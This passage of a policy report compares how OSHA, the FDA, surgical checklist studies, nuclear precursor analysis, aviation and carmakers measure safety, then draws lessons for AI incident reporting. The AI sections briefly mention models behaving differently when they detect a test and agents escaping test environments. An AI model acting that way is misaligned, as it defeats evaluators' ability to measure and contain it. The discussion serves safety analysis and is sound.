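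These studies also bear on the reward that OSHA offers members of its voluntary programme, which is exemption from routine inspections. If those inspections prevent injuries, the exemption could cause some. The effect is probably smaller at members' sites than at the hazardous workplaces in the studies, but the programme would reduce injuries overall only if it prevented more than the exemption caused.

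### Evaluations since 2009

ISHN's *OSHA begins evaluation of Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) reported that OSHA responded to GAO's report by promising a comprehensive evaluation. An internal working group finished an evaluation in August 2012 and made 34 recommendations, many about how to run and monitor the programme. GAO then marked its request for performance goals and measures as implemented, although OSHA had continued to say that injury rates were the most appropriate measure of the programme's impact.

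Later audits examined whether OSHA followed its own rules and whether those rules were strict enough. The 2013 audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that 13% of members had injury rates above their industry's average or citations for breaking safety rules. OSHA's policy could let a site with high rates stay in the programme for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors it considered, and that a site above the average was not necessarily failing to protect its workers. This reply is reasonable, but it fits poorly with using the same rates as the main evidence that the programme works. In a 2017 audit, the same office checked whether OSHA had followed up deaths and serious accidents at 23 member sites, but it too did not test whether membership prevents them.

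OSHA still publishes a yearly comparison of members with their industries. Its *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* covers 1,006 sites outside construction and puts their average injury rate 53% below the industry figure. It counts the difference as 3,605 injuries that members "avoided". Applied to the useless programme in the example above, the same method would show 100 injuries avoided in the year before its members joined.

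The 2024 evaluation also highlights 479 sites that had no recordable injuries. A short clean record is weak evidence of safety at a small site, as it is at an AI developer. In an industry that averages three injuries per 100 workers a year, a 20-worker site with the average injury rate would have no injuries in about 55% of years.

None of these reviews compared members with similar non-members, and no controlled evaluation of the programme from after 2009 has been found. OSHA could have built one into its recruitment drive by randomly choosing which eligible workplaces its staff approached. It could then have compared injuries at all the workplaces it approached, including those that never qualified, with injuries at the rest. Such a trial would need to be very large. If one in ten of the approached workplaces joined and membership cut their injuries by 20%, the average reduction across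 all the approached workplaces would be only 2%. The federal inspection lottery could barely detect a larger effect than that with 13,251 workplaces.

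## Medicines and surgical checklists: when a regulator demands a controlled study and when practice goes ahead without one

OSHA could run its voluntary programme for decades without a controlled evaluation, but US law requires a drug company to show in controlled studies that a new medicine works before selling it. No such law covers how surgeons and nurses work together, and thousands of hospitals adopted a surgical safety checklist after a study with no control group. Later studies produced widely different results on how much the checklist helps.

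### What American law requires of a drug

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress amended the drug law to require companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The definition, quoted in AgencyIQ's *In marked shift, the FDA is increasingly tolerant of single pivotal trials*, requires evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence must allow such experts to conclude fairly and responsibly that the drug has the effect its label claims.

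The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines an adequate and well-controlled study in a rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*. The purpose of a study is to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that changes by itself, the placebo effect or biased observation. Researchers may compare patients on the drug with patients who receive a placebo, a different dose, no treatment or an established treatment over the same period. They may also use a historical control, comparing their patients with records of similar patients who did not get the drug.

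Historical controls are risky because the earlier patients may have been sicker or had worse care in ways the records don't show. The rule therefore reserves them for special circumstances, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality or drugs with an obvious effect, like general anaesthetics. Suppose a disease kills 95% of patients within a year, and 10 of 20 patients on a new drug survive the year. Without the drug, the expected number of survivors is one, and the chance of ten or more is far below one in a million. No plausible difference in nursing care would explain that result, but the comparison is sound only if the death rate without the drug is known.

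Rare diseases may have too few patients for a large trial. The FDA can waive individual criteria for a particular study, but a company that asks for a waiver has to explain why the criterion doesn't fit, what it did instead, and why the result still amounts to substantial evidence.

For many years the FDA usually expected two successful trials. If a drug does nothing, a trial has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit (the conventional threshold allows 5% false alarms, half of which point towards harm). The chance that two independent trials would both show one is one in 1,600. In 2026, FDA leaders announced that one trial would become the default, according to Prometrika's *Substantial evidence of effectiveness*, which describes the reaction as mixed. On its own, this change raises the chance of a false success from one in 1,600 to one in 40, though the FDA could compensate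 by demanding a stronger result or other supporting evidence.

### Why case reports count for harm but not for benefit

Under the same rule, the FDA does not count isolated case reports as evidence that a drug works. Uncontrolled studies can support a controlled one but can't be the sole basis for approval.

The FDA treats case reports of harm very differently. Companies must quickly pass on reports of serious reactions that the drug's label doesn't mention. When the FDA broadened an earlier version of this requirement, it explained that such reports were the most likely to reveal serious problems that the clinical trials had missed, and so to lead to a new warning or other action. In the worst cases, the drug can be withdrawn from sale.

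A trial can be too small to detect a rare harm. By the rule of three, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, hundreds could still suffer liver failure, and individual reports may be the first sign. A few reports can be strong evidence when the harm is otherwise very rare. For example, if a form of liver failure strikes one person in a million each year, and 100,000 people take a new drug for a year, the expected number of cases among them is 0.1. The probability of three or more occurring by chance is only about one in 6,500. Three recoveries among 100,000 patients would not be evidence that the drug works, because people often recover without treatment. Case reports of a common harm, such as heart attacks in elderly patients, are also weak evidence, because the harm often occurs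 without the drug.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A regulator can lift a mistaken warning when better data arrive, although some patients will have missed a useful drug in the meantime. After a mistaken approval, patients may spend years taking a useless drug instead of a good one. Companies also have much more reason to publicise recoveries than injuries. Case reports about AI developers are similarly skewed towards good outcomes.

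### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points. Before anaesthesia, staff check the patient's identity and allergies, among other things. Before the first cut, they introduce themselves and confirm that the patient has had any antibiotics needed to prevent infection. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms the count of needles and sponges.

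In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and rural Tanzania. They recorded results for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% of patients (about 56) to 0.8% (about 32), and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

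The hospitals had a lot of help. The researchers required a local leader and management support, told each hospital where its care was falling short, and visited every site. They did not pick operating rooms at random to use the checklist, because staff in the other rooms would probably have started using it too.

Results from individual hospitals raise some doubt about how the checklist worked. At one hospital in a high-income country, staff were already carrying out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients. That share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The unmeasured team briefings may explain the fall, as may luck or the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to do better when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that the overall improvement did not depend on having an observer in the room, but teams without an observer may still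 have known about the study.

At a hospital in a poorer country, the cause is much clearer. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This hospital contributed a lot to the overall result, but complications at the other hospitals still fell from about 10% to 7%.

Hospitals adopted the checklist quickly. By the time the study appeared in January 2009, Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had national programmes, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). The study's senior author, the surgeon Atul Gawande, said there "should be no time wasted" in introducing it. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. But in the paper, Gawande and his colleagues called for further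 study of how the checklist worked and how long the effect would last.

### Ontario's much smaller change

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared surgery at 101 hospitals during a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist and a three-month period after, leaving out the three months on either side of the change. Their data covered more than 215,000 procedures.

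After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. For deaths, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, which rules out an effect close to the near-halving in the WHO study but not a modest benefit. If the checklist really caused the fall of 0.06 percentage points, it prevented about 64 deaths among the 106,370 procedures in the later period, which would easily justify the few minutes it takes.

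### A trial that decides only the order

A stepped-wedge trial allows researchers to run a randomised study of a practice that every unit is going to adopt anyway. They draw lots for the order in which the units adopt it, one after another, until all have changed. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports such a trial in five surgical specialties at two hospitals in Norway. After three months of baseline records, the specialties started using the checklist one at a time, at intervals of three to four weeks.

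| Place in the draw | Baseline | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| Second | No | No | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| Third | No | No | No | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| Fourth | No | No | No | No | Checklist | Checklist |
| Fifth | No | No | No | No | No | Checklist |

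Suppose complications are falling in every specialty because of better anaesthetics. In a before-and-after study, that fall would look like an effect of the checklist. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers can take a single month, when every specialty has the better anaesthetics, and compare the specialties that have the checklist with those still waiting for it. They have to adjust for the date, because most operations with the checklist happen late in the trial. If they simply compared the overall complication rates with and without the checklist, the difference would still include the trend.

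In the Norwegian trial, the complication rate fell from 19.9% before the checklist to 12.4% after it. The paper's lower headline figure of 11.5% leaves out 820 operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist. Those operations had a complication rate of about 15%, still well below 19.9%, so completing the checklist was probably not the only reason for the improvement.

Another reason is that the mix of patients changed. Orthopaedic operations, which led to far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of those with a completed checklist. Haugen and colleagues still found a large effect after adjusting for specialty, date and patients' health. Their most cautious estimate, roughly converted, implies that the checklist would reduce a complication rate of 19.9% to about 12% (95% range 9% to 16%).

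That range is probably too narrow. The lottery assigned only five specialties, and patients in the same specialty share surgeons and routines, so the thousands of operations provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. The lottery also put all three specialties at the larger hospital ahead of the two at the smaller one, so the comparison is partly between hospitals. The trial is good evidence that the checklist reduced complications, but only moderate evidence of how much.

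| Study | Operations | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 7,688 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 215,711 | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 5,295 | 1.6% and 1.0% (completed checklists only) | 19.9% and 12.4% |

The fall in deaths in Norway was not statistically significant, because there were only about 28 deaths before and 20 after. The result is consistent with both a large benefit and no benefit.

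### Why the results differ

Ontario's large share of day surgery, which few patients die from, explains little of the disagreement with the WHO study. Day surgery made up about 60% of the procedures, but even among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell by only 8%, from 1.71% to 1.58%. The starting rate for these patients was slightly above the WHO study's.

How researchers counted complications matters more. Haynes and colleagues trained people to look for them, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records. Those records showed wound infections in 0.6% of patients, compared with 6.2% in the WHO study before the checklist. Records that miss most complications could easily hide an improvement. But they are much less likely to miss deaths, which also fell far less in Ontario.

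Hospitals in rich countries may have had less room to improve. At the four high-income sites in the WHO study, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The fall was statistically significant only at the poorer sites.

The hospitals also adopted the checklist under different conditions. Those in the WHO study had local leaders and visits from the researchers, while Ontario's had a deadline for public reporting. Nearly all of Ontario's hospitals ran training or another special programme, but the province did not require formal team training. The AHRQ, an American health research agency, attributes the Norwegian success largely to a structured process for introducing the checklist.

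By their own reports, hospitals in Ontario used the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial on the study, thought such high compliance was unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Patients there whose teams completed it had much lower odds of dying than patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while those whose teams partly completed it did no better. Teams are most likely to skip steps in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference, so the result doesn't prove that the checklist works when people use it.

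Poor use is a plausible explanation for Ontario's result, but the same explanation could be offered for any failure. To test it, observers would have to watch a sample of operations and check whether hospitals that used the checklist properly improved more. Even if those hospitals did improve more, Ontario's figures would remain the better guide for a government that planned to impose the checklist in the same way, because the benefit to patients depends on how staff actually use it.

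If surgical deaths in Ontario were already falling, that trend could account for part of the province's small improvement. A decline of 5% a year would explain nearly half of the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% over the nine months between the midpoints of the two periods. The same trend would explain very little of the WHO result, where deaths nearly halved in less than a year, so Haynes and colleagues are right that background improvement is an unlikely explanation for it.

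Selective publication could make the rest of the literature look too favourable. Complications fell significantly at six of Ontario's 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three. If the checklist did nothing, chance would produce two or three significant changes in each direction. Any of the six could have published an impressive before-and-after study, and the other 95 might not have published their results.

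People who had promoted the checklist objected strongly to the Ontario study. In a commentary published by Longwoods, critics including two leaders of the WHO study's work in Toronto disputed the Ontario study's methods and feared that publishing it could harm patients. Their experience gave them useful knowledge of how hospitals had introduced the checklist, but also a stake in the answer. In the subtitle of *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues ask whether the checklist was "Overpromised or Underdelivered", and it was probably both.

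### The 2002 argument about waiting for proof

Doctors had argued about whether to wait for this kind of evidence long before the checklist existed. *Making Health Care Safer*, a report for the AHRQ by Shojania, Duncan and McDonald (2001), reviewed the evidence for 83 safety practices. There was good evidence for specific medical measures, such as ways to prevent infections and blood clots, and much weaker evidence for computer systems and methods borrowed from aviation. The report was influential, with more than 500,000 copies ordered or downloaded by September 2002, according to the AHRQ.

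*What Practices Will Most Improve Safety* (Leape, Berwick and Bates, 2002) praised the report but argued that some safety practices don't need a trial. Anaesthesia had become much safer through many sensible changes to equipment, training and procedures, although nobody had proved that any one of them saved lives. Patients would have died while hospitals waited for proof of each change. The report's chapter *Drawing on Safety Practices from Outside Healthcare* also describes how hard it is to identify what made aviation and anaesthesia safe.

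Shojania, Duncan and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Safe but Sound* (2002), that plausible practices can fail or do harm. For example, experts once recommended giving beta-blockers, which slow the heart, to some patients around the time of surgery. MDedge's *Patient Safety Strategies Often Lack Evidence Base* describes a later review of 22 trials, in which the drugs appeared to increase the risk of a dangerously slow pulse and low blood pressure. Hospitals also set up emergency teams to reach deteriorating patients before their hearts stopped. Some early studies found fewer deaths, but Australian researchers found no substantial benefit. Even a harmless practice uses money and staff time that a hospital could spend on a proven one.

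The checklist results give each side some support. Leape and colleagues can point out that the checklist was cheap, that hospitals introduced it within a month, and that the only randomised trial among the three studies found fewer complications. If Ontario's small fall in deaths was real, each year of delay there would have meant around 250 more deaths.

But the results also support Shojania and colleagues' warning, since a practice that seemed obviously useful and had an impressive first study did far less than promised when a whole province adopted it. Checklists may not be harmless either. In Ontario, the odds of a complication after day surgery were 2.55 times as high once hospitals had adopted one. This may well be due to a problem with the records, or to chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made, but a regulator would expect a drug company to investigate such a result.

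How much evidence a checklist needs may depend on what is on it. A programme in 103 intensive care units used a checklist to make sure that staff followed several steps already known to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. This was another before-and-after result, but good evidence for the individual steps made it much more credible. Earlier studies also supported the antibiotics on the WHO checklist, finding that giving them at the right time prevents a third or more of wound infections. The introductions and briefings had less evidence behind them, so they most needed a trial.

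Hospitals could introduce the checklist and test it at the same time. The Norwegian trial took ten months, and every specialty in it had the checklist by the end. Ontario's hospitals adopted theirs at different times over more than two years, so the province could have randomised the order without delaying the final adoption date. Haugen and colleagues note that a randomised trial was no longer possible in Britain because the checklist had already become national policy.

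## Nuclear power and airlines: learning from near misses when accidents are rare

The Norwegian hospitals could test a checklist within a year because about one operation in five led to a complication. Reactor meltdowns and airline crashes are much too rare for that. In the more than four decades since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, about 100 American reactors have run without another meltdown. By the rule of three, even 4,000 reactor-years without a meltdown would rule out only rates above about one meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years. Both industries therefore study near misses as well as accidents.

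### Inspections by other operators

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit, after the Three Mile Island accident. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Oil & Gas Journal reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every 24 months. A team of about 20 people, some on loan from other nuclear companies, spent five to six weeks on each inspection. INPO then graded the plant and announced the grades at a conference of the utilities' chief executives. Insurance premiums have also depended partly on the grades.

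A chief executive with a badly run plant therefore had to face the others, who had good reason to care. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered nuclear power as a model for the oil industry, noted that neither the public nor the government would let the nuclear industry operate if it had many accidents. Members of Responsible Care had a similar interest in one another's conduct, but in its early years the program didn't require outside checks of what they reported. Nuclear operators also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal regulator that can shut a plant down. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing is a useful supplement to government regulation but can't replace it.

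INPO inspected all 104 American reactors, so there are no uninspected ones to compare them with. If equipment failures and emergency shutdowns became less common after 1979, the plants probably became safer in those respects, but the decline wouldn't show how much INPO contributed. The NRC also ordered many changes to equipment and operations after Three Mile Island, and the operators had just learned from a frightening accident.

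INPO could still draw lots for the order of its plant visits, as the Norwegian researchers did with surgical specialties, to measure how its inspections affect minor, frequent events. This would not measure the effect of INPO membership, because the plants waiting for a visit would also be members.

### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure water over an area of about 16 square inches. The plant's owner concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

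The plant's official rating had not indicated the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* recounts that on the same day in April 2002, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers and reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) adds that the NRC had let the plant postpone the shutdown for crack inspections. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force found that the near miss was preventable and that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience from operating reactors.

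INPO keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it had rated the plant any more accurately. If its teams kept to a two-year schedule, they would have visited three or four times while the nozzle was leaking, but the hole was still there in 2002.

Davis-Besse is a single case, so it can't show whether highly rated plants are safer on average. Researchers would need to compare every plant's rating with its near misses in the following years. They couldn't use ratings given after a near miss, because inspectors lower a plant's rating when they find a serious problem, so low ratings would match near misses even if ratings couldn't predict them.

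### From a near miss to a probability

The NRC calls an event a precursor if it could have led to core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel, had other things gone wrong too. Since 1979, the NRC has estimated how close each precursor came to causing core damage.

The process starts with reports that plants must file by law. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), a scientist at the laboratory that built the NRC's models describes compliance as "virtually absolute", because the NRC has inspectors permanently at every plant and penalties are severe. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Reviewers screened out 141, and analysts judged nine of the remaining 24 to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

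When an event passes the screening, analysts adjust a computer model of that plant to match what happened. The model consists largely of event trees. Each tree starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches at every safety system according to whether the system works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage gives the total probability of core damage.

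If a dangerous event occurred, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts treat it as certain and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed. If equipment was only broken or degraded, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the event usually counts as a precursor if the calculated probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The plant's owner has 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis.

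The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) applies this to Davis-Besse. Besides the corroded lid, the plant had debris and unsuitable paint that could clog its emergency sump. After a large break, pumps first flood the reactor from a storage tank, then recirculate the water that collects in the sump. If the sump clogs, the pumps may run out of water. The most likely path to core damage had three steps.

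| Step | Probability | Where the NRC got it |
|---|---|---|
| The lid gives way within a year, causing a large break | 0.03 | A simulation based on experts' estimates of the hole's size and growth |
| Debris clogs the sump | 0.2 | The middle of a range from 0.1 to 0.4 |
| The pumps cannot keep working despite the clog | 0.8 | A study by Los Alamos National Laboratory |

The probability of the whole path is 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048. (The NRC's model gives slightly less because it uses a rounded hourly rate for the break.) Other paths, mostly through smaller breaks, bring the total to about 0.006, or one in 170.

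The result depends mainly on the first two numbers. The probability of a large break is normally about five in a million per year, so the corrosion had made one about 6,000 times as likely, but that estimate rests on experts' judgement of how an unseen hole was growing. The chance of a clogged sump is even more uncertain. In 1975, the first major study of reactor risk put it at one in a million, with no real explanation, and later models used one in 20,000. Research published in 2002 suggested that the risk was much higher at many plants. Analysts had underestimated it for decades, and no large break had occurred to expose the mistake.

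The NRC tried other plausible assumptions and got totals between 0.002 and 0.03. The highest is about 15 times the lowest, but even the lowest is above the threshold for a significant precursor. The analysis therefore supports the conclusion that the event was serious much more strongly than it supports the specific estimate of one in 170.

It also shows how assessing problems separately can understate their combined risk. With the rest of the plant assumed normal, the lid added about 0.0006 to the probability of core damage. The sump and a fault in the plant's high-pressure pumps each added only a few millionths. Together, the three problems added ten times as much as the lid alone, because if the lid had broken, the plant would have needed the sump and pumps, which were likely to fail.

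### Adding up the near misses

To estimate how often core damage should be expected, analysts add the probabilities from all the precursors and divide by the years of operation:

Estimated rate = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / reactor-years

Suppose 100 reactors run for a year and have three precursors, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001 of leading to core damage. Adding these probabilities and dividing by 100 reactor-years gives an estimate of about one core-damage accident in 83,000 reactor-years. If the only evidence were that no accident happened in those 100 reactor-years, it could rule out only rates above about one in 33, at 95% confidence. Most of the extra information in the estimate comes from the model used to calculate the probabilities. If the model understates each probability tenfold, the estimated accident rate will also be ten times too low.

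Analysts used 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that core damage would occur 2.3 times per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 104 reactors would have such an accident about every four years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about 14 times lower. INPO had just been founded and might have contributed to the drop, but so might the changes that the NRC ordered. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because a few severe events can make up most of the total. In the ten years to 2024, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the risk.

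Sattison warns against using these reports to infer long-term trends in risk, because the rules for selecting events and the models both changed repeatedly. For example, from 1984 plants had to file a detailed report on every emergency shutdown, and from 1987 analysts left precursors below one in a million out of their main results.

Hunter found no statistically significant increase in any type of precursor between 2015 and 2024, and concluded that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remained effective. The finding only weakly supports that conclusion, because a moderate rise would be hard to detect with about seven precursors a year, and a flat rate doesn't show what the rate would have been under weaker oversight. But the 74 precursors are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, and no event since Davis-Besse has reached a one-in-a-thousand chance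 of core damage. Changes in the rules could explain some of the decline, but a fleet that was becoming much more dangerous would probably not have this record.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In the late 1990s, US airlines, aircraft makers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a voluntary group that aimed to cut the risk of death on American airlines by 80% in ten years. Its experts studied accident investigations and listed what had gone wrong at each stage. For each possible remedy, such as better warnings that a plane is about to hit the ground, they estimated how likely it would have been to prevent past accidents, then weighed that along with how practical it was. Airlines and regulators adopted the best remedies.

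The team claims that fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. To measure risk, it scores each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1, then divides the total score by the number of flights. This is sensible because the result doesn't depend on how large or full the crashed plane was.

The total is small, however. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over 23 years, equivalent to 13.9 full planeloads. That is an average of about 1.8 planeloads every three years, and one crash with no survivors would raise that average by more than half. A large percentage fall over a few years could therefore be partly luck.

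Flying was also becoming safer without the team. According to the oil spill commission, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though airlines were operating at least ten times as many flights. The accident rate had therefore fallen about thirtyfold before the team existed. MIT News reports that the risk of death per passenger boarding has halved every decade worldwide since the late 1960s. If American risk would have halved anyway between 1998 and 2008, it would have ended at 50% of its starting level instead of the claimed 17%. The team and everything else particular to the United States would then account for a further cut of about two-thirds. But the worldwide figure is a rough comparison, since it covers countries that started with far more dangerous airlines and could copy American methods.

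Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents* (2026) credits the long fall in accident risk to technology and a positive safety culture. As a manufacturer, Airbus has an interest in crediting technology, but newer aircraft did replace older ones in those years, and regulators made some of the same remedies compulsory. All of these changes may have helped, but the overall fall in risk doesn't show how much each contributed.

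A comparison between types of accident would be more convincing. If ground warnings work, crashes into terrain should have declined more than accidents the warnings could not prevent. The team's chart already divides accidents into 14 categories, so this comparison is possible, but with only 65 accidents, many categories would have too few for a firm answer.

### Why voluntary reports reveal causes but not rates

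Airlines also learn from incidents that hurt nobody. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to a NASA programme in return for some protection from penalties. A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway can explain that two rows of lights looked alike. Investigators can then inspect the lights, and one report may be enough to justify changing them.

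Counting such reports is much less useful, because the count depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people choose to report. Suppose an airline has 1,000 near misses in a year and its crews report 10% of them. Managers then promise not to punish anyone who reports a mistake. The next year there are 800 near misses and crews report 25%, so the number of reports doubles from 100 to 200 even though there were fewer near misses.

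| | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year | 800 | 25% | 200 |

The airline's reports have doubled while its near misses have fallen by a fifth. Anyone judging it by the number of reports would conclude that it had become more dangerous, and might punish it for being open. It is just as easy to mistake fewer reports for greater safety. Employers in OSHA's voluntary programme, for example, could lower their recorded injury rates by discouraging workers from reporting injuries.

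Comparing kinds of incident has the same problem. Crews may report a confusing instruction from a controller more readily than their own tiredness, so many reports of confusing instructions don't prove that these are the greater danger.

Estimating an incident rate requires knowing what share of incidents goes unreported. Flight recorders can help because they record an unstable landing whether or not the pilot reports it. Compulsory reporting also helps if someone checks it, as NRC inspectors do.

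### What AI would need

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and describes industry groups as key to the safety improvements in both. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can do a lot to reduce AI risks by using developers' own expertise and resources, without burdening them excessively. It makes five recommendations to industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. The paper's evidence, which includes incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories, can show what the industry groups did and that safety improved. It is weaker evidence that the groups caused the improvement, because nearly every operator took part and regulators were active throughout.

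The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that studies how the nuclear power and airline industries report and investigate incidents, in order to design similar systems for AI accidents and near misses. AI developers could copy the reporting fairly easily, but it would be much harder to use their reports to calculate a rate of disaster, because AI lacks several things that the NRC's calculation needs.

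The NRC's event trees all lead to one well-defined outcome, core damage, whereas AI frameworks cover several very different disasters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

AI also has no validated model of how a near miss becomes a disaster. Nuclear operators have tested similar pumps many times, so analysts know roughly how often a pump fails to start. A safeguard on an AI model has no stable failure rate, since attackers can study it and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Even in nuclear power, engineers badly misjudged the sump at Davis-Besse, a simple physical system that they had studied for decades.

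Nuclear analysts can pool data from similar reactors that run for decades, while AI capabilities change quickly. Nuclear analysts also know how many reactor-years their reports cover, and inspectors check that the reports are complete. AI developers do not publish comparable records of use, and one of the 2026 AI break-ins went unnoticed for about three months. New legal duties to report incidents may make the records more complete, but they cannot provide the missing model.

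Developers could still use part of the method without inventing probabilities. After an agent escapes a test environment, for example, they could map the path from the escape to severe harm and mark which defences worked, which failed and which were never triggered. An escape is more alarming if only one safeguard was left to prevent that harm than if four independent safeguards were. Reviewers should assess all the weaknesses present at the time together, since the three faults at Davis-Besse were much more dangerous in combination than separately.

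The AI industry would probably need two kinds of reporting. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, and warns that confusing them can produce systems too broad to act on or too narrow for useful oversight. Staff could share mistakes confidentially so that other developers learn the causes. To estimate how often incidents happen, developers would have to report every incident in a separate category with a fixed definition. The estimate would also require a record of how much the models were used and an outsider who can search the logs for incidents the developers missed.

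## Cars: a voluntary pledge and driverless fleets measured by crash data

American police record about 6.7 million road crashes a year, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so researchers can count harm directly instead of relying on near misses. They have used crash records to test a braking system that carmakers voluntarily pledged to install, and to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

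### The braking pledge

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their cars and light trucks by September 2022. The deadline for heavier pickups and vans was September 2025. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't. The carmakers negotiated the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

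The pledge set a low performance standard. The brakes had to slow a car by at least 10 mph in one of two track tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both (IIHS, 2016). A car could pass even if it hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test. Lowy (2016) reported in *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* that some safety advocates wanted a regulation instead, because nobody could enforce a pledge.

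Each carmaker reported the share of its new vehicles that had automatic emergency braking, and had to reach 95% to meet the pledge. IIHS and NHTSA published yearly updates. The counts below come from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

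| Production year ending in August | Carmakers that had met the pledge, of 20 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 |

The carmakers supplied these figures themselves, but anyone who doubts a figure can buy the car and test its brakes. Outsiders can't test most of an AI developer's internal safeguards this way.

### The rule that followed

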